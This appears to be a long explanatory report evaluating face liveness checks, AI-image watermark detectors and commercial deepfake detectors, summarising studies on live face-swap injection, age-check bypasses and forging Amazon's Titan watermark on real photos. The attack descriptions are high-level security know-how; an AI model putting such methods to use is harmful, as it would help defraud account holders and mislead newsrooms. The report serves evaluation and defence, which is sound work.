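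Li and colleagues present this as a security problem, because an attacker could pick victims from the group that gets through most easily. The experiment didn't test that directly, since it used no fakes and measured only how often the services rejected real people. At least with videos like these, a man using TC's check was more likely than not to fail on the first try, and the obvious problem for him is that he can't open an account. The attacker's advantage is plausible, but testing it would require the same comparison with fakes made from men's and women's photos.

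### Client apps and the vendors' replies

Sending files straight to the vendor's service leaves out the customer's app, which might add protection. So the researchers also tested four Chinese apps whose makers the vendors listed as clients, again under code names: an airline, an insurer, a financial company and a city's citizen card. Five volunteers registered accounts and let the team attack them by replacing the camera's picture with live fakes. All four apps, each with between 15 million and 330 million users or downloads, accepted the fakes. Since the volunteers had agreed to the use of their accounts, the test covers only the face check, not whatever else a thief would have to get past.

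Vendors outside the six did little better. A French still-image service accepted 90% of the fakes and a Korean one 52%. Of four demonstration apps, three accepted the fakes in at least four of five attempts. The fourth, which did check that the video was continuous, resisted them. With better-prepared videos, the researchers could lower its attack confidence score from 0.99 to about 0.5, its threshold, but they couldn't get past it reliably. None of the vendors was American, so the study has no rate for Amazon's or Microsoft's liveness check.

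Li and colleagues reported their results to the vendors. They say the vendors confirmed the findings, and one said it was working on a deepfake detection project. In the same year, Giorgio Patrini, chief executive of the deepfake detection company Sensity, said in Biometric Update's *Sensity alleges biometric onboarding providers downplaying deepfake threat* that identity-check vendors had downplayed Sensity's results, although it had told them months before publishing. Both accounts may be right, since Sensity had something to sell and the university researchers didn't. The code names in the LiveBugger study protect the vendors' clients from copycat attacks, but a bank can't tell from the paper whether its supplier was tested or has since fixed anything.

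*Living a Lie* (2024), a study from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, analyzed 18 software libraries that add face recognition to mobile apps. It found security flaws in more than half, mostly in how the liveness check was built into the app, and reported that attackers could exploit them cheaply without synthetic media. Of 802 apps that used these libraries, about 40% inherited the flaws. Better fake detection on the provider's servers would not help those apps if an attacker can interfere with the check on the phone.

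### Google's selfie-video sign-in

On 23 July 2026, Google introduced a new way to recover a locked account using a selfie video. Gronberg and Forszt (2026) explain in *Introducing selfie for sign-in* that the account holder records a short video with a few guided head movements. If they later can't sign in, they record another, and Google compares the two. Gronberg and Forszt say this sign-in has "multiple layers of security" against fake photos and deepfakes, including the comparison with the saved video and the head movements. The feature is part of Google accounts and other companies can't rent it, but it does the same job as the checks in the LiveBugger study.

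Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, then tested the feature twice on an account it owned. In *Red-teaming Google's new selfie video sign-in proves liveness is not enough*, Khambholia reports that a colleague followed Google's prompts on a Windows laptop while commercial software replaced their face with another person's in real time. Google's enrolment step accepted the swapped face both times and saved it as the reference for later sign-ins. Khambholia withholds the names of the tools and the details of the method.

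Two successes in two attempts are weak evidence of how often such fakes succeed. If Google accepted only half of them, both attempts would still succeed a quarter of the time. Khambholia acknowledges this, and adds that Reality Defender took over no account and did not test whether anyone could use the saved face to get back in. News reports were less careful. Biometric Update's *Reality Defender red team enrolls fake faces in Google's biometric account protection* opens by saying that the liveness check fails to protect enrolment, log-in and recovery, but the test covered only enrolment.

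It isn't obvious what an attacker would gain from enrolling a fake face. Google's *Take, manage & use a selfie video* says that nobody can add a selfie video while locked out of the account, so the attacker must already be signed in. They could then enrol their own face, since nothing in Google's description suggests that it would compare the face with an identity document. A deepfake would mainly spare them from leaving their own face on file. A fake face matters more for Google's other use of selfie videos, confirming that a suspicious account belongs to a real person and not a bot. But Google requires a phone or tablet for that, and Reality Defender used a laptop.

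The more serious attack would be to sign in to a stranger's account with a live swap of the stranger's face. Google's stated protection against deepfakes concerns this step, so the enrolment test doesn't contradict it. The test does show that the head movements alone didn't expose a live face swap. The next obstacle would be the comparison with the saved video, a stage that rarely stopped a good fake in the LiveBugger study. In the experiments on BD and TC, the service matched 93% to 100% of the fakes to the victim. Google may have other signals, such as the device or location, that would block this attack. Khambholia recommends such signals, alongside the deepfake detection that Reality Defender sells, and says that no single control is enough.

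Neither Biometric Update's article nor ID Tech Wire's *Reality Defender Enrolls Synthetic Face in Google Selfie Sign-In Test* includes a response from Google. The company didn't withdraw the feature. Landymore (2026) reported on 19 September, in *Google Now Asking For Users' Video Selfies to Verify Their Identities*, that Google was prompting people on its home page to record a video.

Google doesn't offer selfie recovery to business accounts, children's accounts or people in its Advanced Protection Program, which is for users at high risk of attack. The exclusion seems sensible if Google regards the selfie as a convenience for people who would otherwise lose their accounts, though Notebookcheck's *Google account*, published the day after the launch, calls it ironic that the people who most need protection can't use it. Notebookcheck rates the selfie as safer than a text message for recovering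 an account, and passkeys as safer for everyday sign-in.

### Age checks on adult websites

Laws in several European countries now require adult websites to check visitors' ages, and many sites use outside providers for this. One common method estimates a visitor's age from their face. It doesn't compare the face with a reference picture, so a fake doesn't have to resemble a particular person, only an adult.

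Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, mapped the age checks on 154 adult sites in four European countries and then tried to bypass them. Their attacks included injecting fake media, reusing someone else's proof of age and exploiting flaws in how websites had connected the checks. They conclude that most of the age-check methods, including face age estimation and an identity document combined with a selfie, are largely ineffective in practice, and that some fail against cheap attacks that anyone can carry out. They also cite news reports of people passing age checks on Reddit and Discord with the faces of video game characters.

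One objection is that regulators want age checks to stop children from stumbling on pornography, not to defeat every determined teenager. The paper responds that the checks harm the privacy of millions of adults by collecting their faces and identity documents, and that a check that is easy to get round may not justify this harm. The response seems right for the weakest checks. Holding up a game character takes hardly more determination than clicking "I am over 18", so a site that accepts the character collects its honest visitors' data and keeps out few others.

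### What the certificates test

Buyers of a liveness check often rely on a certificate, and certificates usually concern presentation attacks. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test a system against them and how to report the results. It uses two error rates, which Xu and colleagues define in their glossary:

APCER = attacks that the system accepts as genuine ÷ all attacks

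BPCER = genuine attempts that the system rejects as attacks ÷ all genuine attempts

In this report's terms, the first is the miss rate and the second is the false alarm rate. A vendor has to report both for the result to mean much, because a system that rejects everyone has an APCER of zero.

Testers who follow the standard present things like photos, screens and masks to the camera. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard does not cover deepfakes sent through a virtual camera, which is software that the computer treats as a camera. Notebookcheck says the same about the tests run by iBeta, a testing laboratory, and by FIDO, an industry alliance for sign-in standards.

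In the LiveBugger study, a German vendor code-named BI had passed ISO/IEC 30107-3 tests at levels A and B, which grade attacks by the effort they take. BI's silent-video check still accepted 84% of the deepfakes, and its version with requested actions accepted 82%. The certificate was probably accurate, because BI had shown that it could recognize objects in front of a camera, and the researchers sent the deepfakes without putting anything in front of one.

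A separate technical specification from the European standards body CEN, CEN/TS 18099, sets out how to test whether a system detects injected biometric data. Laboratories have begun to distinguish injection attacks from presentation attacks in their tests. ID Tech Wire mentions recent independent tests of liveness tools from Innovatrics, a face recognition company, that examined attacks through a digital video channel separately. Customers whose users apply from their own phones and laptops should ask for evidence on injection, because an attacker can replace the camera's video on those devices. Where the operator owns the camera, as with a cash machine or passport gate, the certificate for presentation attacks covers much more of the risk.

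### Which requested actions expose a live face swap

Li and colleagues found that requested actions added almost no security. The services in their LiveBugger study asked users to turn their heads and checked that they had, a test that a live face swap passes easily. In October 2026, Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology reached a more hopeful result because they used the actions differently. Their system also runs a deepfake detector while the head is turning, since a swap is most likely to fail in unusual poses.

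The researchers recorded 108 live sessions with six volunteers. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions, wore a face generated by the program DeepFaceLive in another 36, and wore a face generated by FaceFusion in the remaining 36. In each session, they held still for two seconds and then performed five to nine random actions. A detector called UCF, which had not been trained on either program's output, scored the frames.

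On the opening seconds alone, UCF separated fake sessions from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.878. On the average over the actions, the AUC rose to 0.988. Part of that gain may have nothing to do with the actions, because several actions also give the detector much more footage than two seconds of sitting still. The paper has no comparison with a volunteer who holds still for as long as the actions take. Its results for single types of action suggest that this matters, since no type came close to 0.988 by itself:

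| Action | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Moving or turning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face with a hand | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two demands at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Head movements gave the highest score against FaceFusion and nearly the highest against DeepFaceLive, but with only six volunteers, most of the differences from holding still could be chance. The one clear difference was that covering the face made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect than holding still did. An earlier study had found that covering the face visibly disrupted the fakes of 2022. The team suspects the cause is a FaceFusion feature it had turned on, which keeps a hand in front of the swapped face, but it didn't run the program without that feature. A provider that chose its actions in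 2022 and never tested them again could now be asking users for a gesture that helps the attacker.

The fakes also took longer to satisfy each request, with a median of 3.6 seconds for FaceFusion and 4.0 for DeepFaceLive, against 3.1 in genuine sessions. Response time alone distinguished genuine sessions from fakes with an AUC of 0.732. It worked best when users were asked to cover their face, the action that had made FaceFusion's swaps harder to spot in the picture. Some of the delay is the time the software takes to generate each frame, so a faster computer might reduce it. The researchers also discarded sessions that ran out of time, without recording how many there were. If most of those were attacks, the complete system is harder to beat than the published rates suggest.

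The system accepted two of 72 fakes (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). It did far better against live fakes than any of the commercial services did in 2022, but the people who built it also chose the attacks. The rate of false rejections would be hard for a bank to accept, because nearly all of its applicants are genuine.

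## Watermark checks run by Amazon and Google

Liveness checks can't test pictures already in circulation. For those, Amazon and Google each offer a check for the hidden watermark that their own image generators add. Finding the watermark is evidence that a picture came from one of those generators, but researchers have made Amazon's check attribute real photographs to Amazon's generator. The lack of a watermark is only weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

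### How an invisible watermark works

The company that runs the generator chooses a string of bits as its message. As the generator makes an image, software adjusts the pixels to carry the message without any visible change. A matching detector later reads a string of bits from the pixels and compares it with the message. In an unmarked picture about half the bits will agree by chance, so the company has to decide how many must agree before the detector reports a watermark.

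*WMCopier* (Dong, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 40-bit message. If the detector requires 26 matching bits, about 4% of unmarked pictures will pass by chance. Requiring 31 matching bits cuts that to about 0.03%, but the detector will then miss a marked picture if compression has flipped ten of the bits.

Unlike a watermark detector, which finds only marks that somebody added, a detection service that looks for traces of generation, such as odd noise patterns, doesn't need the generator's cooperation. Google began offering such a service to selected business partners in May 2026. It covers other companies' popular models as well as Google's, according to InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026).

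Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits. They follow the C2PA standard, named after the industry coalition behind it. According to AWS's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024), the record in an image from Titan, one of Amazon's generators, lists the model, the platform and the type of task. Cameras can write such records too. Richardson and Kohli (2026), in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, describe how Google's Pixel 10 phone does this for photos taken in its camera app. Credentials can therefore support a claim that a picture is genuine, which a generator's watermark can't. But the record is metadata, which is easily lost when someone takes a screenshot or strips it from the file. OpenAI adds both a record and a watermark to its images because the watermark may survive when the record doesn't.

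An image's watermark and its signed provenance record can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines images that carry a generator's watermark and a signed record stating that a human edited them. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but the signer may have written something false. Anyone who checked only the record on such an image would be misled.

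### What each check covers

Amazon's check runs in Bedrock, the AWS platform for renting generative models. Google calls its watermark SynthID. On 7 October 2026, Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that a standalone website for checking for it was open to the public. Until then, journalists and researchers had to join a waitlist.

| | Amazon's check | Google's SynthID Detector |
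|---|---|---|
| Generators it covers | Titan Image Generator, Nova Canvas | Those of Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow |
| Files | Images | Images, video and audio |
| Access | AWS console in two US regions; a preview version for software | Website, after logging in; about ten checks a day |
| Answer if it finds the mark | "Watermark detected", with a confidence level | "SynthID was detected", and that AI made or edited the file |

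When Amazon previewed Titan, an AWS vice president said that its watermark "cannot be cropped or compressed out", according to ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients*. AWS's current guide, *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model*, describes the detection as highly accurate but cautions that results may be less accurate for modified images.

Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* reports the daily limit on Google's website, citing a Google spokesperson's remark to Ars Technica. The limit is meant to stop people from using the detector's answers to work out how to remove the watermark. Google also lets signed-in users ask Gemini, its chatbot, about a file, and Google Cloud customers can check images in its console.

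### Fakes that carry no watermark

If Amazon's check returns "Watermark NOT detected", the picture may be a photograph, an image from another company's generator, or a Titan image that lost its watermark during editing. Google's site has the same limit, and Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* quotes its notice that "This is not a general AI detector."

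Whether a watermark check detects a fake can depend on when the fake was made. Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess explained in *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* (June 2025) that SynthID worked mainly for output from Google's own services. OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026, so a picture made with ChatGPT today may carry the mark, but one from 2025 doesn't. Meta uses a different watermark with its own detector, and Engadget reports that Microsoft and Anthropic have begun marking AI media without offering the public a way to check it. Ruling out the large companies' generators would therefore take several tools, and the fake could still have come from face-swap software that runs on a home computer.

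Suppose a newsroom receives 100 pictures, of which 40 are fake, and ten of the fakes come from generators that Google's detector covers. If the detector makes no errors, it flags those ten, and 30 of the remaining 90 pictures are fake. A result of "no watermark found" therefore lowers the chance that a picture is fake from 40% to 33%. A tester who counted every unflagged fake as a miss would report a miss rate of 75%, even though the detector made no errors.

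Fakes made to deceive are probably less likely than others to carry a watermark, because their makers can pick a generator that doesn't add one, though some don't bother. In July 2026, SynthID exposed a fabricated image of US senator Mitch McConnell. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the mark was still readable after people had taken screenshots of the image and shared it on several platforms. The positive result gave reporters something definite to publish, which a negative result would not have done.

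### Real photographs attributed to Titan

Watermark checks can also raise false alarms, and an attacker can cause them. Dong and his colleagues, at Zhejiang University in China, collected 5,000 images from Titan and used them to forge Amazon's watermark on pictures that Titan had not made. They had no access to Amazon's watermarking software and didn't know how it worked. They submitted four sets of 100 forgeries to Amazon's check, whose highest confidence rating is 3.

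| Pictures given the forged mark | Classified as Titan-generated | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from ImageNet | 99% | 2.89 |
| Photographs from MS-COCO | 100% | 2.97 |
| Celebrity photographs from CelebA-HQ | 100% | 2.98 |
| Images made by Stable Diffusion | 100% | 2.94 |

The service thus attributed 299 of 300 real photographs to Titan. Its error on the Stable Diffusion images was different, because a model did generate them and the check only named the wrong one. The team also forged the watermark on photographs and web images from outside these collections. The check flagged all of them, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

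A customer couldn't have filtered out the forgeries by trusting only the highest confidence rating. Even in the ImageNet set, which had the lowest average, at least 89 of the 100 pictures must have received a 3. With an older forging method, only 28% to 42% of the pictures were flagged, and those received a 2. The study doesn't compare either method with untouched photographs, but the older method's results suggest that Amazon's check rarely flags a photograph by accident. By the researchers' measure of image quality, the new forgeries were also too close to the originals for people to see the difference.

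Dong and colleagues worry mainly that the generator's owner could be blamed for illegal or offensive pictures that its model never made. The danger of real photos being passed off as generated seems at least as serious for news. A politician photographed somewhere embarrassing could circulate a copy of the photo with a forged watermark, along with Amazon's finding that its generator made the picture. An editor with the unmarked original file could rebut this, but someone who saw only the copy could not.

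The study showed that Amazon's service could produce false positives when the researchers tested it, contrary to Engadget's statement that a tool that merely looks for a watermark "should eliminate the chance of false positives". Even without an attacker, some unmarked pictures will match by chance, as in the 40-bit example, although a company can make such matches very rare.

Google's label creates a milder version of the problem without any forgery. As Search Engine Journal points out, "made or edited" covers both a picture generated by a model and a real photo touched up with Google's tools. The detector also doesn't indicate which part of a file AI changed. The label is accurate for a touched-up press photo, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the event never happened.

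### Amazon's update and possible defences

Dong and colleagues reported the attack to Amazon and worked with its Responsible AI team on a fix. In a statement printed in the paper, Amazon says that on 28 March 2025 it released an update that "improves the watermark detection robustness" of Titan and Nova Canvas, maintains the existing detection accuracy and requires no action from customers. The researchers confirm that Amazon deployed a solution, but they report no test of the updated service.

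The 99% to 100% rates therefore describe the service before the update, and how much they have fallen is unknown. If Amazon's detector still accepts the watermark in Titan images from before March 2025, forgeries based on those images might still pass. Otherwise, the check now misses some of Amazon's own older output. Amazon's remark about maintained accuracy suggests that the detector still recognizes older images, but the remark isn't explicit on this point.

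The paper tests two defences on watermarks whose code is public. In the first, the generator picks at random from a pool of messages, so there is no single pattern to copy. With 100 messages in the pool, 73% to 78% of forgeries still passed, and an attack that used more resources raised the rate above 90%. The second defence ties the watermark to the content of the picture. The attack failed against one such scheme, Tree-Ring, where 3% to 6% of forgeries passed at a threshold that also lets through 5% of unmarked pictures. The paper describes such schemes as promising but still at an early stage of research, with no known commercial use.

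The researchers couldn't test the attack on SynthID because Google's detector wasn't open to the public then. It is now, but Google limits each account to ten checks a day, so one account would need 40 days to submit 400 pictures. The limit hinders both attackers and independent testers.

### Whether SynthID survives ordinary processing

*Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) lists cropping, compression, filters and screenshots among the changes the mark is meant to survive. Google's own paper, *SynthID-Image* (2025), gives the most precise figures, with a detection result of 100% for unaltered images and an aggregated result of 99.59% for altered ones. On the site, Google advises collecting several pieces of evidence before deciding, because "no signal is completely robust".

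Evidence from outside Google supports the same conclusion but consists mostly of single cases, such as the McConnell image, and general judgements. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) states its judgement in the title, and a French account of the article, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, describes the mark as particularly resistant to editing and compression. EBU Spotlight, a site of the European Broadcasting Union, warns that heavy compression or tampering could still hamper detection. None of these sources gives a detection rate measured on a large, known set of marked images that had passed through social media.

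Reporters who relied on Gemini before the website opened also got inconsistent answers, a problem that had little to do with the watermark's durability. In January 2026, the White House posted an altered photo in which the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong appeared to cry during her arrest. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) reports that the outlet asked Gemini three times whether the picture carried SynthID. Gemini first answered that SynthID indicated the use of Google's AI, and The Intercept published that finding. Gemini then called the picture an authentic photograph without mentioning SynthID, and finally answered that SynthID showed the image was not made with Google AI.

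Gemini's second answer was wrong, since the White House didn't dispute the alteration. Its third could be correct if someone used another company's tool. Google told The Intercept that it couldn't reproduce the first result, but it never explained the discrepancy, so nobody outside the company knows whether the detector first detected a watermark that wasn't there or later missed a real one.

Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking outlet, found a more consistent fault that summer. When its staff uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini appeared to repeat the SynthID result for the first file each time. Google told the outlet on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the issue. This fault doesn't readily explain the contradictory answers in January, which were about a single picture.

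The likely weak point is the chatbot between the user and the detector. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini checks for the watermark and then uses "its own reasoning" to compose a reply. An error can come from the detector or the language model, and the user sees only the reply. The new website returns the detector's result without a chatbot's commentary, so its errors should be easier to trace.

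## Commercial detectors on deepfakes from social media and politics

Companies such as Hive, Reality Defender and AI or Not sell services for detecting fakes that carry no watermark. Customers pay them to detect fakes, so a missed fake is a failure of the product.

Two studies tested commercial detectors on fakes that people had shared online. On images, the best tool was right 82% of the time in one study and 94% in the other. Results on video were worse, and several commercial tools did worse than answering "fake" every time.

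### What a detector learns

A developer trains a detector on a large collection of genuine and fake pictures. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its patterns, and a final layer combines them into a score for how likely the picture is to be fake. During training, software adjusts the network to reduce the error between each score and the correct answer. The network learns whatever statistical difference separates the genuine pictures from the fakes, without being given a description of what a fake looks like.

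Some of those differences are traces of the generator. Many image generators produce a small, compressed version of a picture and then enlarge it with a decoder, which leaves a faint pattern in the pixels. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, suspect that their company BitMind's image detector relies partly on this pattern. The detector had an AUC of at least 0.999 on 18 of 21 generators but only 0.856 on Hourglass, which produces pixels directly. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete, because the detector also caught images from Imagen 3, a Google model whose predecessors worked directly on pixels too.

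Other differences are side effects of how the pictures were collected. Miyachi and Uys cite an analysis showing that differences in compression and resolution distorted results on GenImage, a popular collection of more than a million pictures. A detector trained on such a collection can score well by recognising how a file was processed instead of whether the picture is fake.

A new generator may leave traces that the detector has never seen. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), Richings, Leblanc and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London built a detector with an AUC above 0.998 on current fakes. The share of fakes it caught fell by more than 30% on fakes made with techniques from six months later.

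Recompression can defeat a detector even if the generator is familiar, because it removes the fine detail that contains many of the generator's traces. In a test on face swaps, the AUC of BitMind's detector fell from 0.936 to 0.855 after JPEG compression and to 0.799 after the pictures were shrunk to 128 pixels. Social media platforms often compress and shrink uploads, so a fake can lose some of its traces without any effort by its maker.

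### Collecting and labelling fakes in circulation

Most older test sets consist of fakes that researchers made themselves, often with a few known programs. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead consists of items that people came across in 2024 and suspected were fake. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site that checked media for journalists and fact-checkers, and later for the general public. Users sent links or files, or tagged the site's bot on X. The team added X posts that other users had flagged as manipulated, and kept only images and videos with photorealistic faces.

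The collection holds 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. It probably contains more hard cases than a random sample of social media would, because people tended to submit what they couldn't judge themselves.

Seven people labelled the items, three of them experienced and four research interns. They looked for the original with a reverse image search and checked what fact-checkers had written. They could also label an image fake if it showed at least three visible signs of AI, such as waxy skin, merged fingers or misspelled lettering. They left out anything they couldn't settle, which would have excluded fakes with no visible flaw and no traceable source. If such fakes are also harder for software to detect, the published scores overstate how well the detectors work.

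The audio labels have a more obvious weakness because they depend partly on the detectors being tested, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge. When the sources didn't settle whether a clip was fake, the team labeled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors flagged it.

To check consistency, the team's leader relabelled a tenth of the items and disagreed with 9% of the image labels and 6.6% of the video labels. The researchers infer that human analysts are at least 90% accurate and that detectors should be able to match them. That comparison favours the analysts, because agreement between two colleagues following the same rules doesn't measure accuracy, and the analysts could search the web while the detectors had only the file. But every disagreement about an image involved the label "unknown", never real versus fake, so the remaining real and fake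 labels are probably quite reliable.

### Open detectors fall to near guessing

Chandra and colleagues first tested nine open-source detectors, three for each type of media. On the test sets their developers had used, the detectors had AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00. On the new collection, the best had an AUC of 0.63 and most were close to 0.5.

The researchers summarise the relative loss of AUC as 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a detector that loses 45% of a near-perfect AUC is barely better than that. The three video rows in the study's table give an average loss of about 41%, not 50%, but the conclusion is the same.

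There is good evidence that unfamiliar generators caused part of the loss. Two of the video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models, the technique behind OpenAI's Sora, than on other clips. After the team retrained them on part of the collection, which included such clips, the gap shrank to 5.4%. Retraining helped less when only some faces in a clip were fake, or when someone had altered an object or the background.

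### The best commercial services

The team then tested 22 commercial models from Hive, Reality Defender, Pindrop, AI or Not, Hiya, Fraunhofer and Sensity AI, in the versions available in December 2024. None of the vendors had seen the data. Because each query cost money, the researchers ran every model on a subset and only the top three for each type of media on the whole collection. They highlight one service per type:

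| Media | Accuracy | AUC | Share of fakes caught | Share of "fake" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 82% | 0.90 | 71% | 99% |
| Video | 78% | 0.79 | 77% | 77% |
| Audio | 89% | 0.93 | 84% | 89% |

None of the commercial models reached 90% accuracy. Labeling every image "fake" would have scored 61%, so the 82% accuracy on images was only 21 percentage points above that baseline.

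If the image service scored every image, the published rates imply that it missed about 350 of the 1,208 fakes and flagged only about nine of the 767 genuine images. A "fake" verdict was therefore strong evidence, but a "genuine" verdict was weak evidence because nearly a third of the images labelled genuine were fake. The video service's errors were more balanced, but it was less useful because it also flagged about one in five genuine videos.

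Which model is best also depends on the measure. The study's supplement ranks a different image model first, with 86% accuracy, a slightly lower AUC of 0.88, and 79% of fakes caught. Later papers quote the 82% figure. For video, the top service was well ahead of the others. The second had 66% accuracy and the third 59%, compared with 53% for answering "genuine" every time.

### A tuned open detector at 81%

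Chandra and colleagues also retrained the open detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%. The video and audio detectors came within a few points of the commercial services, but the image detectors remained far behind. After retraining, one image detector, which adds a simple final layer to a general-purpose vision network, labeled everything fake and so scored 63%.

In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, graduate students at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried that method with more training settings, particularly slower learning rates. They retrained the whole network because training only the final layer had done worse in their early runs. Using the same split, they trained on 1,161 images and tested on the other 789. Two of their detectors reached 81% accuracy, the better of them with an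 AUC of 0.89, and a third, built on a 2015 network design, reached 79%.

The free detector scored one point below the leading paid one, but it had trained on pictures from the same websites and year as the test pictures, labelled by the same people. The vendors did not have this training data, so the small gap is limited evidence that they have no secret method. The 81% also has a margin of error of about three points either way, and is less impressive beside the 86% in the supplement.

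Detectors with equal accuracy can also make different errors. The tuned detector could catch a little over 30% of the fakes with no false alarms, whereas the paid service caught 71% with about nine false alarms. These figures come from different operating points, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. Still, a newsroom that must avoid calling a genuine photo fake should compare how many fakes each detector catches without false alarms, rather than their accuracy.

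Chandra and colleagues suspect that commercial detectors do better mostly because of well-chosen training data, and the Georgia Tech result supports them. An organisation with about a thousand recent, labelled examples of the fakes it receives could probably train a detector that performs nearly as well as a paid one on similar material. It would have to keep collecting examples because the fakes change, and a subscription largely pays someone else to do that. Free detectors used as downloaded aren't updated this way, and they did badly in the second study too.

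### Nine commercial tools on political images

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, used 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which collects political fakes and suspected fakes posted online since 2018, mostly about US politics. Ten hired annotators first judged each item by eye, without looking anything up. Researchers who specialise in political deepfakes then checked the doubtful items against fact-checking sites and their own knowledge of events.

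In September 2025, the team ran the images through nine commercial tools and the videos through three of them. They accepted each tool's verdict, as an ordinary user would, and applied a threshold of 0.5 where the tool gave only a score. They also ran the same material through open detectors and general vision-language models. None of the 15 open detectors had an AUC above 0.75 on the images, while four of the commercial tools had AUCs above 0.94.

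Lin and colleagues report a "false acceptance rate", which is the miss rate. They don't report false alarms, but readers can calculate them for most of the tools from the accuracy and the miss rate. The results fit a set of 200 fake and 32 genuine images, not the 214 and 18 given in the paper's methods section, so 14 images may have changed label.

| Tool | Accuracy | AUC | Fakes missed | Genuine images flagged (worked out) |
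|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 93.5% | 0.96 | 5.5% | 4 of 32 |
| Incode | 91.1% | 0.53 | 2.6% | Unclear |
| Is It AI | 89.6% | 0.96 | 12.0% | 0 of 31 |
| AI or Not | 89.2% | 0.95 | 12.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Hive | 83.6% | 0.94 | 18.5% | 1 of 32 |
| Winston | 61.6% | 0.86 | 43.5% | 2 of 32 |
| BrandWell | 59.0% | 0.39 | 31.6% | Unclear |
| Deepfake Detector | 49.6% | 0.69 | 58.5% | 0 of 32 |
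| Illuminarty | 49.4% | 0.70 | 57.1% | Unclear |

Answering "fake" every time would score 86% on these images, and only the first four tools did better. The order of those four means little. Is It AI and AI or Not each got 207 images right, and Is It AI ranks higher only because its score appears to be out of 231 images instead of 232.

Deepfake Detector flagged 83 of the 200 fakes and none of the genuine images, so its 49.6% accuracy came from labelling too many fakes genuine, not from guessing at random. Winston had the same problem to a lesser degree. Its AUC of 0.86 means that it usually scored fakes above genuine images, so a lower threshold would have caught many more fakes. But a user can't find the right threshold without a set of images already known to be real or fake, and Lin and colleagues doubt that a threshold that works today would keep working as fakes change.

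The false alarm counts are rough because there were so few genuine images. A tool that flags none of 32 could still have an actual false alarm rate of nearly 10%.

### Files the tools rejected

Incode and BrandWell rejected some of the images. Incode, which makes identity checks, rejects a picture if it finds no face or only a very small one. BrandWell accepts only three file formats. Lin and colleagues calculated each tool's results on the images it accepted, so these two were tested on a different set of images from the others. They don't report how many images the two tools scored. Chandra and colleagues likewise left out any file that a model failed to score.

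Incode's results in the table look contradictory. Its accuracy was 91.1%, but its AUC of 0.53 means that its scores barely distinguished fakes from genuine images. Most likely, it labelled nearly everything fake, and most of the images it accepted for analysis were fake.

Incode has good reason to refuse a picture of a burning flag, since its product checks the faces of people signing up for a service. But a tool that refuses half of the day's pictures is less useful to a fact-checker, and the accuracy figure doesn't reflect this because refusals don't count as wrong answers.

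### Political videos

On video, every tool scored below 81.5%, the score for answering "fake" every time. The results are consistent with a test set of 141 fake and 32 genuine videos.

| Tool | Accuracy | AUC | Fakes missed | Genuine videos flagged (worked out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 77.3% | 0.45 | 10.5% | Unclear |
| AI or Not | 75.1% | 0.59 | 17.0% | 19 of 32 |
| Hive | 44.5% | 0.78 | 66.0% | 3 of 32 |

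Hive passed 93 of the 141 fakes as real and flagged only three genuine videos as fake. Lin and colleagues write that its high false acceptance rate shows a strong tendency to label real videos as fake, but by their own definition a high rate means that a tool lets fakes through. One of the vision-language models they tested called every item fake and received a rate of zero. AI or Not did have a false alarm problem, flagging more than half of the genuine videos.

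Hive also had the highest AUC of the three, so its scores ranked the videos best, but its threshold was poorly set for them. A user who picked a tool by accuracy would have chosen Incode, whose scores ranked the videos slightly worse than chance.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked across studies

It's tempting to conclude that commercial detectors improved from 82% in December 2024 to 93.5% in September 2025. The two numbers don't measure the same thing, and the biggest reason is the share of fakes in each set. Accuracy is an average over fakes and genuine items, so it changes with the mix even when the tool's error rates don't. Applying the error rates from the political images to three different mixes gives:

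| Share of fakes | Reality Defender | Deepfake Detector | Always "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86%, as in the political images | 94% | 50% | 86% |
| 61%, as in Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 92% | 64% | 61% |
| 5%, as a moderation queue might have | 88% | 97% | 5% |

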